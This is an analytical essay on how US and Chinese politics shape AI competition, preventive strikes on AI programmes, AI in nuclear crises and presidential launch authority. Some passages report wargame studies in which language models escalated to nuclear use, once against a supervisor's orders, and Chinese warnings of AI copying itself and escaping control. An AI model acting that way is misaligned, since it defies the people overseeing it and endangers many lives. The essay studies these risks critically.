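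Trump cannot run in 2028, so his party's nominee will have to decide whether to defend his position on AI. The midterms gave the nominee reason to be careful about data centres, but no clear reason to stop promising to beat China. Industry money may have less influence than it did, since Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was not working. A candidate could easily support safety rules at home while remaining hostile to China. If voters reward that, the next president may accept safety tests for chatbots but still refuse limits on military AI.

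## What domestic pressures do China's leaders face over AI?

Xi Jinping leads China's Communist Party, its government and its armed forces, and voters cannot remove him. He still depends on senior party members, military officers, the local officials who carry out his plans, and a public whose anger the party fears. These pressures seem to encourage tough language towards the United States and more data centres than China can use, but there is little sign that they are pushing China into a crash programme for superintelligence. Xi's personal power may be a greater danger, because officials whose careers depend on him have reason to hide bad news.

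### Which autocrats start conflicts?

An autocrat whose colleagues can dismiss him risks losing office if a war fails. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks 2012) classifies dictatorships by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether those insiders are civilians or officers. Civilian insiders tend to be sceptical of military force. Officers in a junta can also punish their leader, but they are less sceptical of force. In a personalist regime, no group can reliably restrain or remove the leader, and the people who rise to the top tend to be more willing to use force.

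Weeks found that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies. The dispute rates that Conconi and colleagues calculated for autocracies therefore combine very different governments. But a country's circumstances may shape both its regime and its wars. For example, a state with dangerous neighbours may be more likely to have generals in power and more likely to fight under any government.

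It is hard to say which of Weeks's types China now fits. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, party leaders gradually returned to collective rule and limited the president to two terms, which made China look like Weeks's more cautious civilian type. Xi's government abolished that limit in 2018, and he took a third term as party leader in 2022. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. If nobody can now remove Xi, Weeks's finding that the civilian type is more cautious no longer applies to China. But a leader who purges generals may do so because he thinks they could threaten him.

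### Does nationalist opinion push Beijing to escalate?

*How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (Kelley, 2019) describes a study by the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss that used five surveys taken between 1998 and 2016. Most respondents wanted higher military spending, and most were willing to send troops to reclaim disputed islands. Young people, internet users and elites were especially hawkish. But Weiss said support for sending troops would drop by 20 percent if the question made clear that it meant a fight.

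In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested how the Chinese government's statements affect public approval of it. They ran two national survey experiments among Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of recent events. Respondents then judged how well the government was handling China's territorial and maritime disputes.

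Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, which resembles the audience costs that democratic leaders face. But they approved of vague threats even when no action followed. The government also gained approval when it justified restraint by promising future success, or when respondents read about China's past humiliation by foreign powers.

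A rival's actions can also lower approval of the government. Weiss (2016), in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, reported that approval dipped after each of two American naval patrols, in October 2015 and January 2016. Propaganda may also have made disappointment more likely. About 60% of respondents expected an international tribunal to give China a total or partial victory in its territorial disputes, but in July 2016 a tribunal ruled against it.

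Li and Chen (2018) found harsher public reactions in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Respondents strongly disapproved when the government made empty threats or commitments, because they worried about China's international reputation. The two sets of results are compatible if people punish broken promises but like tough talk that commits the government to nothing specific.

These experiments are a limited guide to AI policy. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise their government even in an anonymous survey, and those who disapprove cannot vote it out. The questions were also about islands, which schools and newspapers have long taught respondents to care about, and few people feel as strongly about computer chips.

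Hawkish opinion may make Chinese leaders more careful. Weiss told Kelley that the government might not want to start "a fire that it cannot put out", and that China had no history of diversionary war. The government also controls how far anger spreads. After the 2016 ruling, police reportedly stood outside the Philippine embassy in Beijing and no protests took place. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, Weiss (2013) argues that foreign governments can learn from such choices. Nationalist protests are risky to allow and damaging to suppress, so allowing them signals that the government may find it hard to back down.

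China can usually keep its threats over AI vague. When Beijing promised unspecified "countermeasures" to the American chip rule of November 2026, it could please nationalists without committing to a particular step. An ultimatum to cut off rare earths on a fixed date would be much harder to drop. The party's promise of technological self-reliance also lets it present patience as a route to later success.

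The public does not clearly demand dominance either. The Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* reports that nine in ten Chinese respondents wanted their country to play an active role in world affairs, but disagreed about whether it should share leadership or dominate.

### Who makes AI policy, and why do local governments overbuild?

Xi and the other top party leaders set priorities, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into national plans. The National Development and Reform Commission guides investment, the industry ministry works with manufacturers, and the Cyberspace Administration writes many of the rules for AI services. Military AI comes under the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

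Provinces and cities do much of the data-centre building. Local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and a new data centre is easy to show to a visiting inspector. Officials may look disloyal if they ignore a national priority, and if they build an unnecessary data centre, they may have moved to another post before anyone notices that it is empty. Companies also have a reason to take part when local governments offer cheap land and subsidies.

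MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that more than 500 data centre projects were announced in China in 2023 and 2024. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. That July, Xi asked officials at a meeting whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

This construction is suboptimal, though it does not quite amount to suboptimal arming, and it requires no hostility towards the United States. But an American analyst who counts the new data centres could mistake local ambition for a rapid national build-up, much as the British Admiralty misjudged German shipbuilding in 1909.

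Xi's question shows that he had heard some bad news about overbuilding, but only after much of the money had been spent. Other bad news may be harder to deliver. The head of a favoured laboratory has reason to exaggerate its progress, and a security official has reason to exaggerate American plans, since neither is likely to lose a job for being too ambitious or too vigilant. A leader who has removed his rivals has fewer people around him willing to challenge either claim. Outsiders do not know how often this happens, because they do not see the reports Xi receives.

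### Superintelligence or wide use?

China's published plans focus on putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for new AI devices and software agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covered areas including industry, science and public services, but set no target for superintelligence.

Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. Beijing is encouraging schools to train students in AI and pressing employers to slow job losses. Rapley thinks Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does but has no intention of slowing its own progress. Because Chinese models still lag, Beijing can respond to American warnings by arguing that the country closest to losing control should slow down first.

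Chinese companies' ambitions for AI go beyond the official plans. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies take artificial general intelligence seriously but think less about superintelligence. The difference between the two may not matter much if self-improving systems advance faster than their developers expect.

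A shortage of advanced chips could also explain why China looks restrained. If Beijing has chosen to prioritize wide use of AI, extra chips should mostly go to running AI in factories and offices. If the shortage has kept it from racing, they should go to much larger training runs. Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China may therefore provide some evidence, although companies will often decide how to use the chips for commercial reasons.

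The evidence supports the judgement of Rendall and colleagues that China is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence. That could change if Chinese leaders become frightened enough. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The data centres and engineers that support widespread use of AI would also be useful in a race.

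### Does Beijing mean its warnings?

In September 2024, Chinese regulators warned in a safety framework that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. A version published a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines for AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. Under the guidelines, developers must improve how they detect and block improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

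Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". He repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Legislation is moving more slowly. A foreign ministry official said in August that China was accelerating research into a broader AI law. On 3 November the national planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026).

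The starkest warning was Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. The essay also warned that AI in military command shortens the time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. According to jacquesthibs, the researcher Matt Sheehan called the passage on survival the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

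Sceptics can read all this as diplomatic positioning. Qing Yuan also condemned unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming "small circles" outside the United Nations, and praised a new AI cooperation organisation that China had helped set up in Shanghai. The essay suggested starting with uncontroversial work such as disaster relief and public health, and did not call for a slowdown. When Anthropic called for one in September, China's state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

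China also benefits from talks that produce little. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

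But a wish to impress foreigners does not fully explain the warnings. They began two years before the essay, and the guidelines for agents place demands on Chinese developers that would be unnecessary if that were the only aim. The party also has its own reason to fear uncontrolled AI, since it works hard to control information and organised opposition. The essay may also help cautious Chinese officials, who can now cite a party journal when they raise the danger. But jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

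Beijing probably worries about losing control of AI, and it uses that worry to gain diplomatic advantage. Its warnings about this are good evidence that it wants safeguards, but weak evidence that it would give up progress to get them. Stronger evidence would be Chinese regulators delaying a leading domestic model on safety grounds while American companies kept releasing theirs.

### The 2027 party congress

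The party holds a congress every five years, and the next is due in 2027. Delegates choose the Central Committee, which formally appoints the top leaders, although senior figures settle the main appointments beforehand. The congress will show whether Xi, who will be 74, takes a fourth term and whom he promotes, so ambitious officials have reason to produce visible successes by then and avoid blame for failures.

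The effect of a congress on foreign policy is much less clear. In September 2012, two months before a congress, Japan bought disputed islands from a private owner, and China responded by sending patrol ships and allowing large protests. In August 2017, less than two months before the next congress, China and India ended a military stand-off in the Himalayas. In August 2022, again two months before a congress, China held major exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. China was tough in 2012 and 2022 and settled in 2017, but another country's action set the timing of both tough responses.

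The United States imposed its first broad chip export controls on China nine days before the 2022 party congress opened. China did not file a formal trade complaint until that December, and it restricted exports of two chipmaking metals the following summer. Its leaders may have wanted to avoid a confrontation before the congress, or they may have lacked a good way to retaliate.

There are too few cases to tell whether the 2027 congress will make China more aggressive or more cautious. Its most likely effect on AI is domestic, as local officials may rush to announce projects and delay reporting problems. China's leaders will also face foreign policy decisions before the congress. AsiaOne reports that the trade truce with the United States expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two leaders extend it.

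### How does this compare with the United States?

In ordinary times, China changes AI policy more slowly than the United States. It has published frameworks and guidelines over two years and is still preparing a general AI law, while Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office. In an emergency, China could move as fast or faster, because no independent court or opposition legislature could delay Xi's orders.

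American policy is easier to reverse than Chinese policy, at least in public. The Trump administration dropped its ban on H20 sales within months, and a new president could change course again. China's leaders can reverse a policy without an election, but doing so may imply that Xi was wrong, so officials have reason to wait for him to move first. His government kept its strict "zero-Covid" controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them within weeks of the November 2022 protests. A dangerous AI programme might also continue long after officials had doubts about it, then end abruptly.

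Dissent over AI is much easier to see in the United States than in China. American AI executives have publicly asked for a slowdown, and voters have rejected data centres. Even there, people can seem to agree more than they do. In a survey reported by The Wire China, about a fifth of China specialists in Washington said they felt social pressure to express certain views, often to advance their careers. Researchers could not run the same survey among Xi's advisers. If some of those advisers are arguing for restraint, American officials may not know it, and may plan for a Chinese leadership more united behind AI competition than it is.

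## How could a hasty decision about AI lead to a military crisis?

A hasty leader could cause a military crisis by attacking a rival's AI programme, by giving AI to the armed forces before anyone knows how it behaves in a confrontation, or by acting on an AI system's advice without checking it. No government is publicly known to have attacked another country to stop its AI research, so the case for expecting one to do so rests on arguments, exercises and older examples. But armed forces already use AI to plan strikes, and researchers have tested what AI models recommend in simulated crises.

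### Attacking a rival's AI programme

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a government trying to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Sabotage might begin with a covert cyberattack and end with missiles fired at data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. The expectation of sabotage should likewise deter governments from seeking dominance through AI.

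The nuclear comparison is weakest on when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run meant to produce superintelligence might look from outside much like one meant to produce a better chatbot. Someone has to judge from incomplete intelligence when ordinary development has become a bid for dominance, and that person may be a president who is facing an election or is quick to anger.

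Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also predict attacks, reasoning from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence would let its first owner overcome any rival's nuclear deterrent, and governments know this, then China or Russia should see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that Washington would not answer a limited attack with full nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman find problems with three ways the United States might avoid this danger. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but that would contradict the argument for racing. It might keep the project secret, but so large a project could hardly stay hidden. A rival might hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but it would then have to be close enough to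 do so.

The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Iraq, three weeks before an Israeli election. The opposition accused the prime minister, Menachem Begin, of timing the raid to win votes. Begin had been considering it for months, and reportedly feared that his opponent, if elected, would not order it. Iraq then expanded its nuclear work in secret. The United States in the early 1960s and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but neither did. The countries attacked have generally been unable to respond with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States both could.

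An attack on an AI programme would require a leader to believe an intelligence report, decide not to wait for confirmation, choose a method and guess how the rival would respond. Suppose a leader thinks that a rival's dominance would cost the country 100 units. An attack would have an even chance of preventing it and would cost 20 units on average, mostly through retaliation. If p is the chance that the rival will achieve dominance when left alone, attacking pays when

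0.5 × 100 × p > 20

or when p is above 40%. If the leader's own position means that they feel only half of the costs, the threshold falls to 20%. This is political bias again. Threat inflation works on the other side of the comparison, by raising p. Haste matters because the formula leaves out the option of waiting. If officials could check the report in a month and the rival needs a year, a leader who orders the attack that night gives up the chance to learn that p was really 5%.

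*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would make states more or less likely to attack. The newsletter Import AI, summarising a version published by the research organisation RAND, reports that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy will not fight over it, so disbelief is a strong protection. This creates a problem for their advisers, because a briefing meant to make a president take AI's dangers seriously could also make an attack look more reasonable.

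Neither Washington nor Beijing currently behaves as though it expects a rival to gain decisive power within months. Washington has sold China advanced chips, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that China's AI community does not treat artificial general intelligence as its "North Star" the way Silicon Valley does. But it also urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might act to keep China from building such a system. Jacob Stokes wrote in the report that if a surprise breakthrough brought China close, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. Iran has already bombed data centres during a conflict with the United States, hitting Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though not to win a race for superintelligence.

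### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The fear behind a preventive attack is usually that AI would let a rival disarm or ignore the other side's nuclear forces. James Fearon, who developed the theory of audience costs, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is very unlikely to give a rival this ability.

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Fearon points out that thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If a plan needed 1,000 independent steps to work, for example, and each was 99.9% reliable, it would succeed only 37% of the time. Better AI could improve the individual steps, but it could not provide a realistic test of the whole plan. The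 defender could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict them.

A perfect missile defence would not solve the problem either, since a desperate state could smuggle a bomb into a harbour. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A richer country with better AI might win a conventional war but could still lose a nuclear confrontation to a rival that cared more about the dispute and was willing to accept more risk.

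If Fearon is right, a leader has little reason to attack a rival's laboratory, because a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion. His argument is strongest for countries with large and well-hidden arsenals, and weaker where a modest improvement in AI might expose a country's forces. He also accepts that a small improvement in a rival's ability to strike first could be dangerous in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to strike.

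The larger difficulty is convincing a leader that a disarming strike is practically impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, stresses that peace depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are correct. Convincing a frightened president could take days of technical briefing, and a president who acts on a first reaction would not hear it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the long stretch before artificial general intelligence arrives, when nobody knows how far a rival has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because companies and governments cut corners to keep up. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely in a race where each side thinks its survival is at stake.

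RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give some evidence of how officials might react to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes these sessions, in which participants responded to a crisis under the guidance of someone playing the national security adviser. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal process. Although they faced no pressure from voters, the belief that time was short was enough to make them want to skip review. This suggests that impulsive decisions do not come only from an impulsive temperament.

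Covert sabotage is probably the most likely form of attack, for the same reasons that secret operations are attractive before elections. Large AI systems also fail for ordinary reasons, so a government could miss real sabotage or blame a rival for a fault in its own cooling system. Mueller notes that threats of punishment do little to deter attacks that nobody can trace. A leader who believes that sabotage will stay secret may therefore order it too readily, and the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

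Some critics would rather make an attack unnecessary than threaten one. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's advances, whatever course the technology takes. In the example above, such preparation would reduce the 100 units that the leader expects to lose. If that loss fell to 50 units, the leader would attack only if p were above 80%.

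### Less time to decide

A leader might order the armed forces to adopt AI quickly to look strong or to keep up with a rival. Years later, perhaps under a different leader, that hasty decision could make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, even if neither government was thinking about the AI race. The consequences would appear only in the crisis.

The US military has already used AI to help plan operations in its war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). AI tools combined intelligence reports, helped to rank targets and assembled plans for strikes. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten American forces as China could, so the war is weak evidence of how two powers with such tools would behave towards each other.

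AI could either lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to decide. Suppose a president must respond to a Chinese move within six hours and analysts need four of them to analyze it, which leaves two for discussion. If AI cuts the analysis to one hour, five hours remain for discussion. But if China's AI also lets its forces prepare an attack so quickly that the deadline shrinks to two hours, the president has only one hour for discussion, half as much as without AI. The security dilemma therefore applies to decision time as well as weapons, because an American government that adopts AI to gain time also gives China a reason to speed up.

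During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposite sides in many regional wars without fighting a major war against each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* attributes this partly to direct communication, to leaders having hours to decide, and to patrons' loose control over the forces they supported, which let them disown an incident. The paper predicts that autonomous weapons and shorter deadlines will weaken these protections. Its model is qualitative and gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

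A crisis over Taiwan could create pressure to strike first. Fearon thinks AI could improve China's ability to hit American bases and ships in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. Many are already vulnerable to missiles. American commanders who expected to lose their forces within hours would want permission to use them first, and Chinese commanders would know this. The United States could reduce this pressure by dispersing its forces or relying more on submarines, but only if it did so before the crisis.

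Rendall and colleagues point out that because AI capability is so hard to measure, both sides could become overconfident, each expecting its own systems to win. They also worry that a weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise matters, but a person with four minutes to study a machine's warning may do little more than approve it.

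Two exercises have explored such a crisis. In autumn 2025 Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran a war game about Taiwan, which a participant describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. He or she played a senior Chinese general alongside political staffers and China specialists. In the scenario, an AI-enabled defensive system helped bring the two countries to the brink of all-out war. The organisers had scripted the crisis, so the game can't show how likely such a failure is.

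In another exercise in July 2026, members of Congress had to weigh responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Such attacks would bring domestic politics into a crisis very quickly. A president can ask the public to be patient about a damaged ship in the Pacific, but voters without electricity will want to know who is responsible and what the government is doing about it, and investigators might need weeks to identify the attacker.

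### AI advice in a crisis

A leader short of time may ask an AI system what to do, or rely on officials who have asked one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as decision-makers for rival countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A 2025 follow-up found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this behaviour.

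Also in 2024, an AI version of the National Security Council advised players in a simulated conflict over the Taiwan Strait. *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports that the AI offered a broad range of options, including some that the human players would have adopted had they thought of them. However, it did not answer specific questions. Such an adviser could be useful when a team has time to follow up, but could be a liability when the team must act before it can do so.

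*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed test of newer models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London (not the Payne who wrote about presidents and elections) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

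Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way. The models showed little of the reluctance to use nuclear weapons that human leaders have shown since 1945, although full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever chose to withdraw or make a concession, even when it was losing badly, and at most the models reduced the violence.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a time limit but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%. It seemed passive in open-ended games, but when a deadline meant defeat it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. There were few games, and Claude and GPT-5.2 met in only six. Even so, the reversal suggests that a defence ministry could misjudge its AI advisers if it tests them in unhurried exercises, since leaders are likely to need them most when time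 is short.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used many more cases and simpler questions. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

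The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers to the same crisis prompt agreeing only 43% of the time. A leader who already wants to be tough could exploit this by asking again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. Three models also chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added to the prompt that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. A nervous official could easily write such a prompt without meaning to influence the answer.

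AI advice may bring domestic politics back into a decision, even when a leader wants a view unaffected by the polls. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate, from 0 to 100, whether a leader should order a military intervention. The experiment collected 64,000 answers across five kinds of conflict, varying seven facts about each, such as likely casualties. The average rating was about 26 points higher when public support was 65% rather than 25%, and a high probability of victory added about 23 points. International condemnation lowered the rating by almost 10 points. Among the drawbacks that affected the rating, civilian deaths had the smallest effect. Several other models also gave the most weight to public support and victory. These models are now old, and a democratic leader has good reasons to care about public support for a war.

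These experiments measured what models choose or recommend, but the danger depends on what people do with the output. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that nuclear simulations with language models have produced alarming headlines. No such simulation shows that a head of government would follow a model's advice to threaten nuclear war. AI could have more influence lower down, where it summarises the intelligence or drafts options, because a president who never consults a chatbot might still choose from options that one wrote.

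### Do arms races lead to war?

Statistics on earlier arms races give only a rough idea of the overall danger. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only three of the other 71. But Wallace counted many pairs of countries separately within the two world wars, which made the link between arms races and war look stronger. When Paul Diehl reworked the analysis in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 77% of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

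Both studies covered only countries already in a dispute, so they could not detect cases where arming had prevented one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by following pairs of rivals through quiet years as well as violent ones. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite this study in arguing that a race for superintelligence could cause conflict. Later work by Rider, Findley and Diehl found that arms races were associated with a higher risk of war only within lasting rivalries. The United States and China are rivals, so the finding for lasting rivalries is the relevant one.

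It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect a war, so a build-up may come before the fighting without causing it. Hostility could also cause both the arms race and the war. Comparing rivals only with other rivals reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because rivals are likely to arm fastest when their relations are worst.

Most of the wars in these studies also took place before 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without going to war with each other, which supports Fearon's view that nuclear weapons changed the risks. And the studies measure arms races by military spending, which is a poor guide to a race run largely by private companies. They give good reason to think that racing makes an existing rivalry more dangerous, but no reliable way to estimate the size of the danger from AI.

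## Which checks inside a country slow a hasty decision?

Delay and second opinions can stop an impulsive order, but to check calculated escalation, people outside the leader's circle must be able to find out whether the stated reason is true and punish the leader if it is false. The United States has some checks of both kinds, but they work best on large decisions that take months. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, and officials can waive or rewrite most of the rules that would slow the military use of AI.

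### The president's authority to launch

In August 1945, after the bombing of Nagasaki, American forces planned to drop a third atomic bomb on Japan. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that President Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval. The National Security Council put the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons into writing in 1948, but that authority still rests largely on policy tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that Cold War planners worried about the military acting without civilian authority and assumed the leader would be sane.

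If American sensors detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A president who wants to strike first can start the process without any warning of an attack. Officers describe the options, most of which planners have already prepared. The president may then consult any or none of the advisers, according to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. An officer in the Pentagon reads out a challenge code, and the president replies with the matching code from a plastic card. Within two minutes the Pentagon sends orders to the nuclear forces, according to Reader Supported News' *The President's Weapon*.

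That account adds that another official, probably the defence secretary, must confirm that the person giving the code is the president. According to Arms Control Today, the secretary's only role is to offer advice. Either way, nobody else has to agree that the strike is a good idea. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) thought that an order given without sufficient cause would succeed, especially if the president chose an existing plan against an acknowledged adversary such as Russia or China.

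Officials have sometimes tried to slow a president informally. Near the end of Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly asked officers to check with him before carrying out a launch order (Axios' *The danger of "sole authority" on nuclear weapons*, 2021), though the accounts are second-hand (Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint*, 2022). His authority to give that instruction was also doubtful, because the president's military advisers must pass on a launch order and nothing in the procedure lets the defence secretary delay it. An officer who obeyed Schlesinger might therefore have been disobeying the president.

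In January 2021 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because she feared that Trump might act recklessly. Milley later acknowledged in a memo to Congress that his job was to advise and that only the president could order a nuclear launch. Neither Nixon nor Trump gave such an order, so these episodes show that officials were worried but not that they could have stopped a launch.

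### Adding other signatures

In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, proposed that two officials should have to certify any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts expected opponents to object that this would interfere with the president's powers as commander-in-chief. He replied that it would help ensure that officers properly carried out the president's commands. It would also spare Congress from having to settle in advance when a president may use nuclear weapons alone. Officers would have a firm legal basis for resisting an order without the certificates, and a hacker would find it harder to fake an order.

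The proposal should work better against an impulsive strike than a planned one. If each of the two officials has an even chance of refusing a baseless order, and they decide independently, at least one will refuse three times out of four. But the president appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so a president who has planned a strike for months can first find people who will sign.

The main objection to requiring extra approval is that it takes time. If enemy missiles are on their way, the president may have only minutes to launch American missiles before some of them are destroyed. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* explains that, for this reason, reformers generally would require extra approval only for first use, not for retaliation. The president could therefore still respond alone to a false warning, which would look like a real attack. If intelligence suggests that an enemy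 is about to launch, striking first would require the signatures, although there might be no time to collect them. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might also find that threat less believable.

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a stricter rule, under which the president could not launch a first strike unless Congress had declared war and explicitly authorised nuclear use. Their bill had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, which opposes such limits. Blair saw a weakness in relying on a declaration of war, because a war can last for years and a president might make a terrible decision long after Congress declared it. He was more interested in adding officials to the chain of command. Opponents could challenge either law as unconstitutional, but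 Mulligan, in *Can Congress Limit President's Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that courts have traditionally been reluctant to settle wartime disputes between Congress and the president.

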